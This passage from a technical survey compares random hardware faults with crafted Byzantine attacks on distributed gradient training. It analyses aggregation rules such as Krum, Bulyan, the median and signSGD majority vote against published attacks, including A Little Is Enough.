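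Copying one gradient doesn't change these averages, but it adds noise because all eight copies carry the same sampling error, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. The standard deviation of the error in the mean rises from about 0.22σ to 0.44σ. Because the useful part has also shrunk to a fifth, the noise relative to the signal is about ten times as large as in a run without faults, yet the model trained with the mean still learned.

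Many papers enlarge the reversed gradient. If each of f workers sends −c times its gradient, the server's mean is on average

(1 − (1 + c) · f/n) · g,

which points the wrong way as soon as f/n exceeds 1/(1 + c). That is one half for c = 1, but only about 1% for c = 100. The table applies the formula to several published tests, including those of Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, and Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries*.

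| Test | Name used | Byzantine workers | c | Mean received by the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | bit-flipping | 8 of 20 | 1 | 0.2g |
| Xie and colleagues | bit-flipping | 12 of 20 | 1 | −0.2g |
| Bolatov and colleagues | bit/sign flipping | 3 of 20 | 1 | 0.7g |
| Dong and colleagues | reverse attack | 2 of 10 | 100 | −19.2g |

The formula assumes that all workers have similar data. Bolatov and colleagues broke this assumption by sorting the MNIST images by digit before dividing them among 20 workers, so each worker has about half of the images of one digit. If both workers holding a digit reverse their gradients, the mean pushes the model away from recognising that digit, and no honest worker has images of it to counteract this. The 0.7g in the table therefore understates the difficulty of this test.

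*Zeno++* (2019), which applies gradients one at a time as they arrive, uses c = 10 and calls the test sign flipping. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) use the same name, but their workers negate what they would have sent without scaling it. *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) also uses this clearer name, but justifies the test as "in the spirit of faults that occur when bits are transmitted incorrectly".

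Wu and colleagues define bit flipping differently, as changing an encrypted message so that the decrypted text changes predictably, but they also simulate it as −c times the gradient. They describe c as a random constant, or simply as 1, and report that the mean could not tolerate even one Byzantine worker out of 50. With c = 1, the mean would be 0.96g, and training should hardly suffer. A single worker can reverse the mean of 50 only if c is greater than 49, so the result must depend on constants much larger than 1.

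In computer security, a "bit-flip attack" flips actual bits in memory. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes attackers who change the memory of a machine running a trained model, often with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The physical event is the same as in an accident, but the bits are not random because the attackers first run a search algorithm to find the bits whose flipping would do the most harm.

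Random bit flips in a finished message could not realistically reverse the sign of every entry in a gradient. With 100,000 entries, all 100,000 sign bits would have to change while the other 3.1 million bits stayed the same. A single error earlier in the computation could do it, because the backward pass starts from one number that multiplies everything after it. A programming mistake that makes a worker maximise the loss would have the same effect. Sign flipping is therefore a reasonable model of certain bugs, but none of the measured hardware faults described earlier took this form.

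### Flipped labels

In label flipping, the faulty worker computes its gradient correctly but from examples with wrong labels. In *Zeno*, Xie and colleagues replace each label y from 0 to 9 with 9 − y, so a picture of a 3 is labeled 6. They suggest software failures or deliberate data poisoning as causes. Other papers shift the labels. Bolatov and colleagues use (y + 5) mod 10, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* uses (y − 1) mod 10, the same shift an off-by-one error would produce.

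The mean can tolerate label flipping for much the same reason it tolerates sign flips. With the usual classification loss, averaging the gradients for two different labels gives the gradient for a mixture of those labels. If 8 of 20 workers flip their labels, the server in effect trains the model to label an image of a 3 as a 3 with 60% probability and as a 6 with 40%. The correct label is still the most probable. With 12 faulty workers, the percentages swap and the model learns the wrong label.

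Xie and colleagues say the mean succeeds in both tests because neither failure changes the size of the gradients. For flipped labels, this is true only early in training. At the network's output, the gradient is the predicted probability of each class minus its target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. An untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1, so the correct and flipped labels produce gradients of the same size. Once the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a 3, the correct label produces an entry of −0.1 for 3, while the label 6 produces +0.9 for 3 and nearly −1 for 6. The faulty workers' gradients therefore become much larger than the honest workers' as the model improves.

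Flipped labels may do no harm. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the proposed defence caught no Byzantine workers under label flipping, yet it reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an "ideal" accuracy of 91.7%. The paper likens the flipped labels to label smoothing, a standard technique that makes the training targets less certain and can improve accuracy on new data. Several other defences did much worse in the same test. A good score under label flipping is therefore weak evidence that a defence can find faulty workers, though a bad score still suggests a problem.

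### Errors that ignore the other workers

All these formulas assume that the corruption does not depend on the honest workers' gradients or on the aggregation rule. Flipping a gradient's sign requires only the worker's own gradient, and sending Gaussian noise requires no gradient at all. This assumption fits real hardware well. The copied gradients in the Zeno experiment are a partial exception, since separate broken machines would have no way to send identical errors.

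The simulated errors match real faults less well in size and frequency. Most of the tests above corrupt between 15% and 60% of the workers in every round, compared with perhaps one or two faulty GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. The formulas also don't reproduce silent degradation, one of the four ways training failed in the experiments by Tyagi and colleagues. In this case, a permanent fault mostly affects the backward pass and adds a small, systematic error to each update. Gaussian noise with mean zero doesn't reproduce this error because it isn't systematic, and sign flips, though systematic, are far too large.

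Independence also makes the mathematics easier, as a recent paper on conformal prediction shows. Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) simulates 100 workers that send model parameters instead of gradients. Twenty are Byzantine, and each has a 0.2 probability of adding Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to any message it sends. The server picks ten workers at random per round, so on average it receives one corrupted message every two and a half rounds.

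In their method, each worker sends only a random selection of M of the D parameters. The expected squared length of the noise is D × 0.1 in a full message and M × 0.1 in a partial one, so with D = 50 and M = 15 it falls from 5 to 1.5. This calculation assumes the noise is independent of the selection. A Byzantine worker that knew which 15 parameters it was about to send could put noise with a squared length of 5 into those 15 alone, which would eliminate the reduction.

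Lari and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend Gaussian noise because it is standard in the field and allows exact formulas. They leave attackers who adapt to the selection for future work. Their experiments include sign flips and an attack based on the spread of the honest updates, but their proof of the reduction covers only noise that is independent of the selection.

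## How is a deliberate attacker modelled, and how much stronger is that model?

The proof by Lari and colleagues relied on independent noise, which nobody can assume when an attack is deliberate. Researchers instead write a threat model, which lists what the attacker can see and do, and look for a guarantee that holds for every attack within those limits.

### Six powers

Threat models for distributed learning grant some or all of the powers in the table. A faulty chip has almost none of them.

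| Power | What an attacker can do with it | A faulty chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing the honest gradients | Send a vector that cancels them, or one that looks like them | Processes only its own numbers |
| Knowing the aggregation rule | Work out the server's result before sending anything | Makes the same errors under any rule |
| Coordinating | Have several workers send vectors that support each other | Fails separately from other chips |
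| Choosing which machines to corrupt | Take those with the most important data or tasks | Fails wherever a defect happens to be |
| Changing machines between rounds | Abandon a machine before the server has enough evidence against it | Usually keeps failing in the same place |
| Remembering earlier rounds | Push the model the same way thousands of times | Keeps no record, though a lasting defect may repeat an error |

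Papers often call an attacker "omniscient", but they mean different things by it. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and all the other vectors. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) also gives them the true gradient g and the current and past values of the loss, but not its future values. A real attacker usually could not know g exactly. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) lets attackers see everything the honest workers compute, but keeps the same workers corrupted throughout training.

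Memory matters because small errors can add up. Suppose a worker shifts one parameter by 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds. If the direction is random each time, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10, but if it is always the same, they add up to 1,000. An attacker can make each shift small enough to pass for sampling noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this defeats any method that does not track which worker sent what in earlier rounds. On some strongly convex problems, its final loss stays above the minimum by at least the order of (f/n)σ²/μ, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. More rounds don't help. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this weakness when the server applies them to each round separately. (If the attacker can switch machines every round, the same limit applies even to methods that keep records.)

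### Random and deliberate choice of machines

How the server divides the work determines whether it matters which machines are corrupt. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2023) studies systems where the server owns the data and gives the same task to several workers so that it can compare their answers. One such scheme, DETOX, takes a majority vote within each group of workers and then applies a robust aggregation rule to the results. Its guarantees depend heavily on the corrupted workers being chosen at random.

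Suppose there are 15 workers in five groups of three, and six of them are corrupt. Two corrupt workers who agree win the vote in their group. An attacker who chooses the machines puts two in each of three groups and so controls three of the five results, enough to defeat a median. Only 270 of the 5,005 ways to pick six workers have this pattern, so six random failures would produce it about 5% of the time. The two failed workers in each group would also have to return the same wrong answer, which separate faulty chips are unlikely to do.

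Konstantinidis and colleagues propose a different assignment, called Aspis, in which every possible trio of workers shares one task. With 15 workers, that makes 455 tasks. If three corrupt workers send wrong answers independently, the server identifies all three and loses only the one task they share. If they coordinate, they can corrupt up to ten tasks by disagreeing only with a chosen set of honest workers, so that the server cannot tell which side is lying. That is still only 2.2% of the tasks, compared with 20% if each task went to a single worker.

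When the server gives each worker a different task, Konstantinidis and colleagues treat every choice of corrupt machines as equivalent. This is reasonable when the workers draw on the same data, but not when their data differ. In the digit-sorted test by Bolatov and colleagues, a random set of three Byzantine workers out of 20 includes both holders of some digit about 16% of the time, while an attacker who chooses the three can always include both.

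### Guarantees for every possible message

Blanchard and colleagues introduced a formal guarantee called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where α is an angle of at least 0° and less than 90°. Let V be an honest worker's gradient, whose average is g, and let F be the server's result when up to f vectors are Byzantine. The rule must meet two conditions:

- **Direction:** ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.
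- **Size:** for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a fixed linear combination of products of the honest moments E‖V‖ᵏ, where the exponents k in each product add up to r.

E is the average over the randomness in the vectors, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is less than 90°. The direction condition therefore means the server moves downhill on average. If g has length 2 and the average result is at most 1 away from it, then sin α = 1/2 and the inner product is at least 2.

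The size condition rules out results that are right on average but far off in individual rounds. In the Gaussian test with s = 200, the plain mean was 0.7g on average, which satisfies the direction condition for this particular failure, with sin α = 0.3. But the size of the noise depended on s, which is unrelated to the honest gradients, so no combination of those gradients' moments can bound the result for every s.

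Krum meets both conditions if n > 2f + 2 and the honest gradients are accurate enough. Writing σ for the spread in each coordinate, the length of g must be more than η√d·σ, where

η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

For 20 workers with six Byzantine, η is about 14.4, so g must be more than 14 times as long as a typical honest worker's error. If the two lengths start out equal, each worker needs a sample more than 208 times as large to meet the condition. The condition gets harder to meet during training because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum.

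*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a newer definition, (f, κ)-robustness, which contains no averages over random samples. Take any n vectors and any n − f of them, and call that subset S. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ × (the mean squared distance of the vectors in S from their own mean).

The inequality must hold for every S because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. For example, the median of the earlier values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −1000 is 1.0, and f = 1. If −1000 is the Byzantine value, the honest mean is 1.05, so the median misses it by 0.05 and the squared error is about 8% of the honest spread. But 1.3 might be the Byzantine value, and −1000 an honest worker's unusual result. The median then misses the honest mean by about 250, and the squared error is about a third of the honest spread, which is now much larger. The coefficient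 κ must therefore be at least about a third.

No rule can do better than f/(n − 2f) in the worst case, which is also a third here. Bareilles and colleagues define each rule's exact coefficient, κ*, as the largest ratio that any vectors and any S can produce. For Krum with 100 workers, only one of them Byzantine, they show that κ* is at least 0.98, while the lower limit for all rules is about 0.01. Krum does badly because it returns a single worker's vector, so it can't average out the honest workers' differences.

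The robustness coefficient leads directly to a result about training. Suppose the honest workers compute exact gradients of their own losses, which differ from their average by a mean squared distance of at most G². After T rounds, *Fixing by Mixing* guarantees a model whose squared gradient length is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*) / T,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change, ℓ₀ is the starting loss and ℓ* is the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears with more training, but the first remains. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* goes a step further and treats the server's result simply as a gradient with a bounded error. Existing theorems about inexact gradients then apply, and the attacker no longer appears in the mathematics at all.

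A guarantee for random failures can be much weaker. It assumes that a particular process produces the errors, and it can hold only on average or with high probability. In the "gambler" test by Xie and colleagues, for example, a rule that tolerates one wrong value per parameter would almost always be safe for any given parameter, but an attacker who controls two workers could send two wrong values for that parameter in every round.

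### What knowledge is worth in a majority vote

Attackers in different papers usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much each power contributes. SignSGD with majority vote makes one comparison easy. Each worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry, the server returns the majority sign, and every worker moves each parameter a fixed step in the opposite direction. A corrupt worker can send only a plus or a minus for each entry, not an extreme value such as −1000 or infinity.

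*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) analyses "blind multiplicative" adversaries. Such a worker computes its gradient honestly, then multiplies each entry by a number it chose before seeing that gradient. It can enlarge the gradient, randomise its signs or reverse them. Enlarging the gradient does not change its signs, and Bernstein and colleagues show that reversing every sign does the most damage.

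Let p be the probability that an honest worker has the right sign for a given parameter, with p above 1/2, and let a = f/n be the fraction of corrupt workers. A worker that reverses its own sign is right with probability 1 − p, so the expected share of right votes is

(1 − a)p + a(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2a)(p − 1/2).

This exceeds one half whenever a is below 1/2, whatever the value of p.

Now suppose the corrupt workers know the sign of the true gradient and always vote against it. They never cast a right vote, so the expected share is only (1 − a)p. It exceeds one half only if

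a < 1 − 1/(2p).

Akoun and Meyer (2022) derived this limit in *SIGNSGD*, and Mengoli and colleagues later derived it for their omniscient attackers. The table shows how far the limit falls below one half when honest workers are often wrong.

| Honest sign is right with probability p | Limit if corrupt workers reverse their own signs | Limit if they know and oppose the true sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
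| 0.51 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

With 100 workers, 30 of them corrupt, and p = 0.6, the 70 honest workers cast 42 right votes on average. If the corrupt workers reverse their own signs, they add an average of 12 right votes, because about 40% of them had the wrong sign to begin with. The total is then 54, and the right sign usually wins. If the corrupt workers know the true sign and all vote against it, the total stays at 42 and the right sign usually loses.

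Adding workers widens this difference. With 100 workers, random variation causes the vote to fail about one time in five against blind attackers. With 1,000 workers in the same proportions, it fails about one time in 200. Against attackers who know the true sign, the vote with 1,000 workers is almost always wrong.

Attackers who know the true sign gain nothing from also seeing the honest votes, because their best strategy is to vote against the true sign regardless. Choosing which workers to corrupt after seeing the votes would help them, at least for a single parameter. If 60 of 100 workers are about to vote correctly, corrupting ten of those 60 forces a tie, whereas corrupting workers at random would take about 17. Most of this advantage disappears in a model with many parameters, because no worker is right about all of them.

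### How far the vote calculation applies

The calculation assumes that honest workers make independent errors and estimate the same gradient, so it leaves out heterogeneity. The convergence proofs also require a smooth loss that is bounded below, gradients with bounded variance, and a sample size per worker equal to the number of rounds, which would be very large in practice.

Bernstein and colleagues also assume that the errors have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, which ensures that p is at least 1/2. Without this assumption, a gradient entry could be 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, to use their example. Its average is 4.1, but it is negative 90% of the time, so a vote among honest workers usually moves the parameter the wrong way. Akoun and Meyer say they don't need symmetry, but their convergence rate uses half of the usual Chebyshev bound on large errors,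 which isn't valid in general without symmetry. The limit on a does not depend on that step.

The value of p also changes during training. If the errors are Gaussian, p is 0.6 when the true gradient entry is about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, and 0.9 when it is about 1.3 times the standard deviation. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 takes a sample about 26 times as large. As the model approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks, p falls towards 1/2, and the fraction of knowing attackers that the vote can tolerate falls towards zero.

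Bernstein and colleagues measured this ratio while training an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with samples of 128 images. By about the 40th pass through the data, it had fallen below 1.15 for every parameter. If the errors are Gaussian, p is then below 0.88 and the limit for attackers who know the true sign is below 43%.

In a separate test on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Bernstein and colleagues trained a network on seven machines. It still learned when three of them reversed their signs, though training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate. If those three machines had known the true signs, p would have had to be above 0.875 for the four honest machines to outvote them on average.

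Mengoli and colleagues tested stronger attackers on MNIST with 27 workers. Training with samples of 64 images failed once more than a third of the workers were corrupt, but training with samples of 512 succeeded even with 13 corrupt workers (48%). This fits the theory, since larger samples raise p. But the attackers did not know the true gradient, so they estimated it by voting among themselves and then all sent the opposite of the result. Tolerating 48% corrupt workers with perfect knowledge would require p to be above 0.96. Mengoli and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

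### When the attacker cannot see the sample

Statisticians have studied a similar difference in knowledge. An *adaptive* adversary sees the data points before changing a limited fraction of them, while an *oblivious* adversary must choose how to change the distribution before sampling. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) describe the difference as one in the order of quantifiers. Against an oblivious adversary, an algorithm must succeed with high probability for each allowed distribution, whereas against an adaptive one, the sample must with high probability be one on which the algorithm succeeds under every allowed change.

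Some algorithms can handle only an oblivious attacker. For example, suppose an algorithm flips a fair coin many times and checks whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker who slightly changes the coin's bias has almost no effect on the chance of a yes, but an attacker who sees the results can get either answer by changing a few dozen flips.

Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a simple change to the algorithm always removes this advantage. After the adversary corrupts a much larger sample, the modified algorithm picks n points from it at random and runs the original algorithm on those. The adversary can no longer arrange the exact number of heads because it doesn't know which flips the algorithm will use. With a large enough sample, the chance of any given outcome differs by at most ε from what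 an oblivious adversary could achieve.

The proof needs a sample of the order of n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴, where k is the largest number of values the adversary could give one point, counting its original value. For an adversary that can only delete points, k is 2, because each point is either kept or deleted. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 500 billion points, before a constant factor. This is an upper limit on the sample size necessary, but some increase is unavoidable.

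Blanc and Valiant show this with the task of estimating how many different values a source can produce when all are equally likely. With a million possible values, about a thousand points are enough against an oblivious adversary that deletes data, but about a million are needed against an adaptive one (ignoring logarithmic factors). An estimate from a small sample relies on how often values repeat, and an adversary that sees the sample can delete the repeats. Later work found that, for some problems with infinitely many possible values, no finite sample is enough against an adaptive adversary that adds points, though one is enough against the oblivious version.

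Attacks can still be worse than accidents despite the equivalence. The oblivious adversary does not see the particular sample, but it knows the algorithm and the true distribution, and it picks the most harmful change it can. A faulty chip's errors also arise without knowledge of the sample, but they are not chosen to defeat the algorithm.

In the signSGD comparison, an attacker who votes against the true sign must know g, which depends on the distribution, but doesn't need to see any honest worker's sample. An oblivious adversary in the statistical sense could therefore use this attack, and the theorem doesn't narrow the gap between 50% and 16.7%. The gap arises because this attacker knows the true sign, while the blind workers of Bernstein and colleagues don't.

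Applying the theorem to training is also difficult. Each worker's gradient would count as one data point, so the server would need far more workers and would ignore most of them. The theorem also covers only a single sample, while an attacker in training can react to earlier rounds.

### Errors that point nowhere in particular

Errors that are independent of the honest gradients can be much easier to tolerate if they also have no preferred direction. In signSGD, suppose the corrupt workers send random signs. Half of their votes are right, so the expected share of right votes is

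(1 − a)p + a/2 = 1/2 + (1 − a)(p − 1/2).

This is above one half for any a below 1. With p = 0.6 and 90% of the workers corrupt, 51% of the votes are still right on average. It takes about 10,000 workers for that one-point margin to reach twice the typical random variation.

The same reasoning works for optimisation with full gradients. Suppose faulty workers add independent noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and honest workers' errors are also symmetric. Each received value is then equally likely to be above or below the true gradient entry, so the median approaches the true value as the number of workers grows, even if most of them are faulty. If 90% add extremely large noise, the server needs about 100 times as many workers to match the accuracy it would have without faults. The limit of one half still applies against attackers.

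Independence alone is not enough to tolerate faults in more than half of the workers. Suppose the true value is 1 and 60% of the workers have the same defect, which adds 5 to whatever they compute. Then 60% of the values the server receives are near 6 and 40% are near 1. It would receive the same values if the true value were 6 and 40% of the workers had a defect that subtracted 5. No aggregation rule can distinguish these cases, even though nobody planned the errors. Stuck wires in hardware can cause such errors.

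## How do crafted attacks pass rules that stop random failures?

Early tests of robust aggregation rules used attackers that sent enormous vectors. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against workers that reversed the gradient and greatly scaled it up, and Krum rejected those vectors much as it would reject an extreme value from a broken machine. In 2019, two papers showed that an attacker can do more harm with vectors tailored to the aggregation rule, often quite small ones. One attack shifts every coordinate by an amount small enough to hide in the honest workers' sampling noise. The other makes the server's result point away from the true gradient.

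### Distance in a million dimensions

A 2018 paper had already found a weakness in rules that compare distances between gradients, which is that small errors in each coordinate add up to a large distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each entry of an honest gradient is off by about σ = 0.001. The error vector then has length of about √(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1, or √d·σ for a model with d parameters. Two honest gradients are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the rule has to accept vectors separated by that distance.

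Two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. Every Byzantine worker sends the mean of the honest gradients with a number γ added to a single coordinate, and the attacker picks the largest γ that the rule still accepts.

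*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) puts the attacker's margin against distance-based rules on the order of √d. For Krum with the minimum number of workers, n = 2f + 3, a rough calculation gives a maximum γ of √f·√d·σ. One of the 2018 tests had 18 Byzantine workers out of 39 and a model with a million parameters, so γ could be about 4,000 times the honest spread in the attacked coordinate.

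In that test, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, Krum's accuracy was 33% lower after 1,000 training rounds. The medoid rule, which also relies on distances, produced no useful model. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, 27 of the 57 workers were Byzantine, and they attacked for only the first 50 rounds. Neither rule's model recovered in the remaining 950 rounds.

The paper's remedy is a rule called Bulyan, which needs n ≥ 4f + 3 workers and has two steps:

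1. Run Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, each time moving the chosen vector to a separate set, until the set contains n − 2f vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of that set and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan's second step removes a single huge entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of the result differs from the honest values by at most on the order of their spread, σ. With 9 of 39 workers Byzantine, Bulyan matched the accuracy of a plain mean over only the honest workers. However, its guarantee still allows an error of σ in every coordinate. Across d coordinates, that error has a length of √d·σ, which is 1,000σ for a million coordinates.

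### A Little Is Enough

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) built an attack that uses this room by making small changes to every parameter at once, always in the same direction. They noticed that earlier attacks and defences assumed that doing damage takes a large change to at least some parameters.

The attacker also needs no access to the honest workers. Its own f workers first compute their results properly, on real data, and these give an estimate of what everybody else is sending. For each parameter j, let μⱼ be the mean of the workers' values and σⱼ their standard deviation. The attack then runs as follows:

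1. Work out how many honest workers the attacker lacks for a majority: s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
2. Choose z so that about s honest values should lie more than z standard deviations above the mean.
3. Estimate μⱼ and σⱼ for every parameter from the corrupted workers' own results.
4. Have all f workers send the same vector, with entries μⱼ + z·σⱼ.

(Workers in this paper send updated parameters instead of gradients. Adding to a parameter has the same effect as subtracting from its gradient, so later papers often write the shift with a minus sign.)

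With 24 corrupted workers out of 50, the attacker is two short of a majority. If all 24 send the same shifted value and two of the 26 honest values lie above it, the other 24 honest values lie below it. The corrupted values then occupy the middle of the sorted list, so the median is exactly the value the attacker sent.

Baruch and colleagues choose z so that a fraction (n − s)/n of a normal distribution lies below it. Here that fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. This formula, from the preprint, counts all 50 workers, but only the 26 honest values follow the normal distribution. Using 26 instead of 50 gives 24/26 = 0.923, which lowers z to about 1.43.

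The version submitted to NeurIPS seems to have corrected this. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) writes the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), in the notation used here. *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula, and *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* puts the limit for 24 workers out of 50 at about 1.5.

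Even the corrected value does not capture the median reliably. If the honest values are normally distributed and the attacker's estimates are exact, at least two of the 26 honest values lie above the shifted value in about 60% of coordinates for z = 1.43, 28% for z = 1.75 and 93% for z = 1. Missing the exact median barely weakens the attack, because the 24 corrupted values are still above almost all the honest ones, which puts the median near the top of the honest range.

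### Why the undefended mean did best

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of them corrupted, and z = 1. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The drops they reported, shown in the table, must be relative to that figure, because a drop of 66 percentage points would put accuracy below zero. The first column of numbers gives a rough calculation of how far the attack moves each rule's result in a typical coordinate, assuming ten corrupted workers and normally distributed values from the honest workers.

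| Rule | Shift in the server's result | Reported drop in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | 20% |

When 10 of 51 workers attack by shifting their values by one spread each, the mean moves by only about a fifth of a spread.

The trimmed mean in this test keeps the 31 values nearest to the median in each coordinate. The corrupted values are close enough to the median that the rule keeps nearly all ten of them and discards 20 honest ones, mostly from the opposite side. The corrupted share rises from 20% to about 32%, and the remaining honest values are skewed toward the corrupted ones.

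Bulyan gives the corrupted vectors even more weight. Its first step keeps 31 of the 51 vectors, which can include all ten corrupted ones. Its second step averages only the 11 values nearest to the median, about six of which are corrupted.

Krum picks a single vector, and here it picks a corrupted one. The corrupted vectors are identical, so they are at distance zero from each other, and with z = 1 each is about as far from the honest vectors as those are from one another. This gives the corrupted vectors the lowest scores. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's parameters by one spread in a separate run without any defence, accuracy was 20.9%. Krum's accuracy was almost the same, at 20%, as expected if it picks a corrupted vector in nearly every round. Even with only 5% of the workers corrupted, Krum's accuracy dropped by a third.

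Baruch and colleagues report that the attack makes the defences consistently select Byzantine workers and discard legitimate ones. On MNIST, with 12 corrupted workers and z = 1.5, the mean again did best and Krum worst.

The mean is still unsafe, because a single worker that sends −1000 ruins it. An attacker who doesn't know whether the server averages or filters outliers can have one corrupted worker send a huge vector while the rest send the small shift. The huge vector ruins the result if the server averages, and a server that filters outliers removes the huge vector but keeps the small shifts.

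### Did the attack refute the guarantees?

The theorems behind these rules are still correct. Krum's guarantee requires the true gradient to be longer than η times a typical honest worker's error, and for 51 workers with ten Byzantine, η is about 20. A shift of one spread per coordinate is about as long as that error. If the gradient were 20 times as long as the error, the shift would change its direction by less than three degrees and have little effect on training. The attack works because real gradients are much noisier than the theorem assumes.

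One reviewer made a similar point, asking, "to play the devil's advocate", whether it was a tautology that defences fail when their working hypothesis does not hold, and wanted more analysis of what was wrong with the hypothesis. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-reviewer also asked for a clearer threat model, since some of the attacked methods might still be robust in their original setting. Another reviewer called the experiments oversimplified and mentioned DRACO, a defence that gives several workers the same task and does not depend on statistical assumptions about the attack.

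A third reviewer asked whether the 12 corrupted workers in the tests had seen the honest workers' data, because the paper did not specify this. If they had, the tests would not support the claim that an attacker doesn't need that data. The claim is plausible even without the tests, because the mean of 12 independent values misses the true mean by about 0.29σ, which is small compared with a shift of σ. Özfatura and colleagues later found that corrupted workers using only their own data could attack at least as strongly, though the finding comes from tests of an extended version of the attack.

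### How large can the shift be?

The tests used larger shifts than the formula for z allows. With ten corrupted workers out of 51, the corrected formula gives z = 0.28, but the CIFAR-10 test used z = 1. A shift can therefore do a lot of harm without making a corrupted value the median, and a later experiment shows how.

Özfatura and colleagues trained a deeper network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them corrupted. The formula gives z = 0.25 for this case. They recorded how often each rule let corrupted values through and the final accuracy. With no corrupted workers, the final accuracy was 88.5%.

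| z | Coordinates where the median is a corrupted value | Accuracy with median | Corrupted vectors that MultiKrum selects | Accuracy with MultiKrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 66% | 45.4% | 100% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 39.4% | 100% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 48.3% | 100% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 47.5% | 0% | 87.4% |

At z = 1 the median never returned a corrupted value, yet the model was barely half as accurate as it should have been. The corrupted values reduce accuracy by changing which honest value the median returns. With five corrupted values at one end, the median of all 25 is two and a half places from the middle of the 20 honest ones, which moves the result by about 0.3σ. Larger corrupted values would not move it further, and the server cannot prevent the shift by checking whether the value it uses is honest.

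MultiKrum behaves quite differently. It accepts every corrupted vector up to z = 1 and none at z = 1.5, where the attack has almost no effect. A short calculation accounts for the sudden change. Each corrupted vector has four identical copies at distance zero, so only 14 of the 18 distances in its Krum score involve honest vectors. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, the squared length of each of those is about (1 + z²)·d·σ². An honest vector has 18 honest neighbours at a squared distance of about 2·d·σ². The corrupted vectors have the lower score as long as

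14 × (1 + z²) < 18 × 2,

which means z below about 1.25. In such a high dimension all these distances are close to their averages, so nearly every corrupted vector passes below the limit and nearly every one fails above it. The calculation doesn't fit every case. For the MNIST test by Baruch and colleagues, it gives a limit of 1.36, and Krum still selected the corrupted vector at 1.5.

Bulyan showed the same sharp change, with an accuracy of 32.8% at z = 1 and 86.5% at z = 1.5. Against the trimmed mean, the smallest shift got through in 99.9% of cases but left an accuracy of 72.7%, while z = 0.5 got through slightly less often and cut accuracy to 36.4%. A shift that always passes the filter may therefore be too weak to matter. Newer tests let the attacker look for the best compromise. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), the attacker knows the server's rule and picks whichever of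 six shift sizes moves the result furthest.

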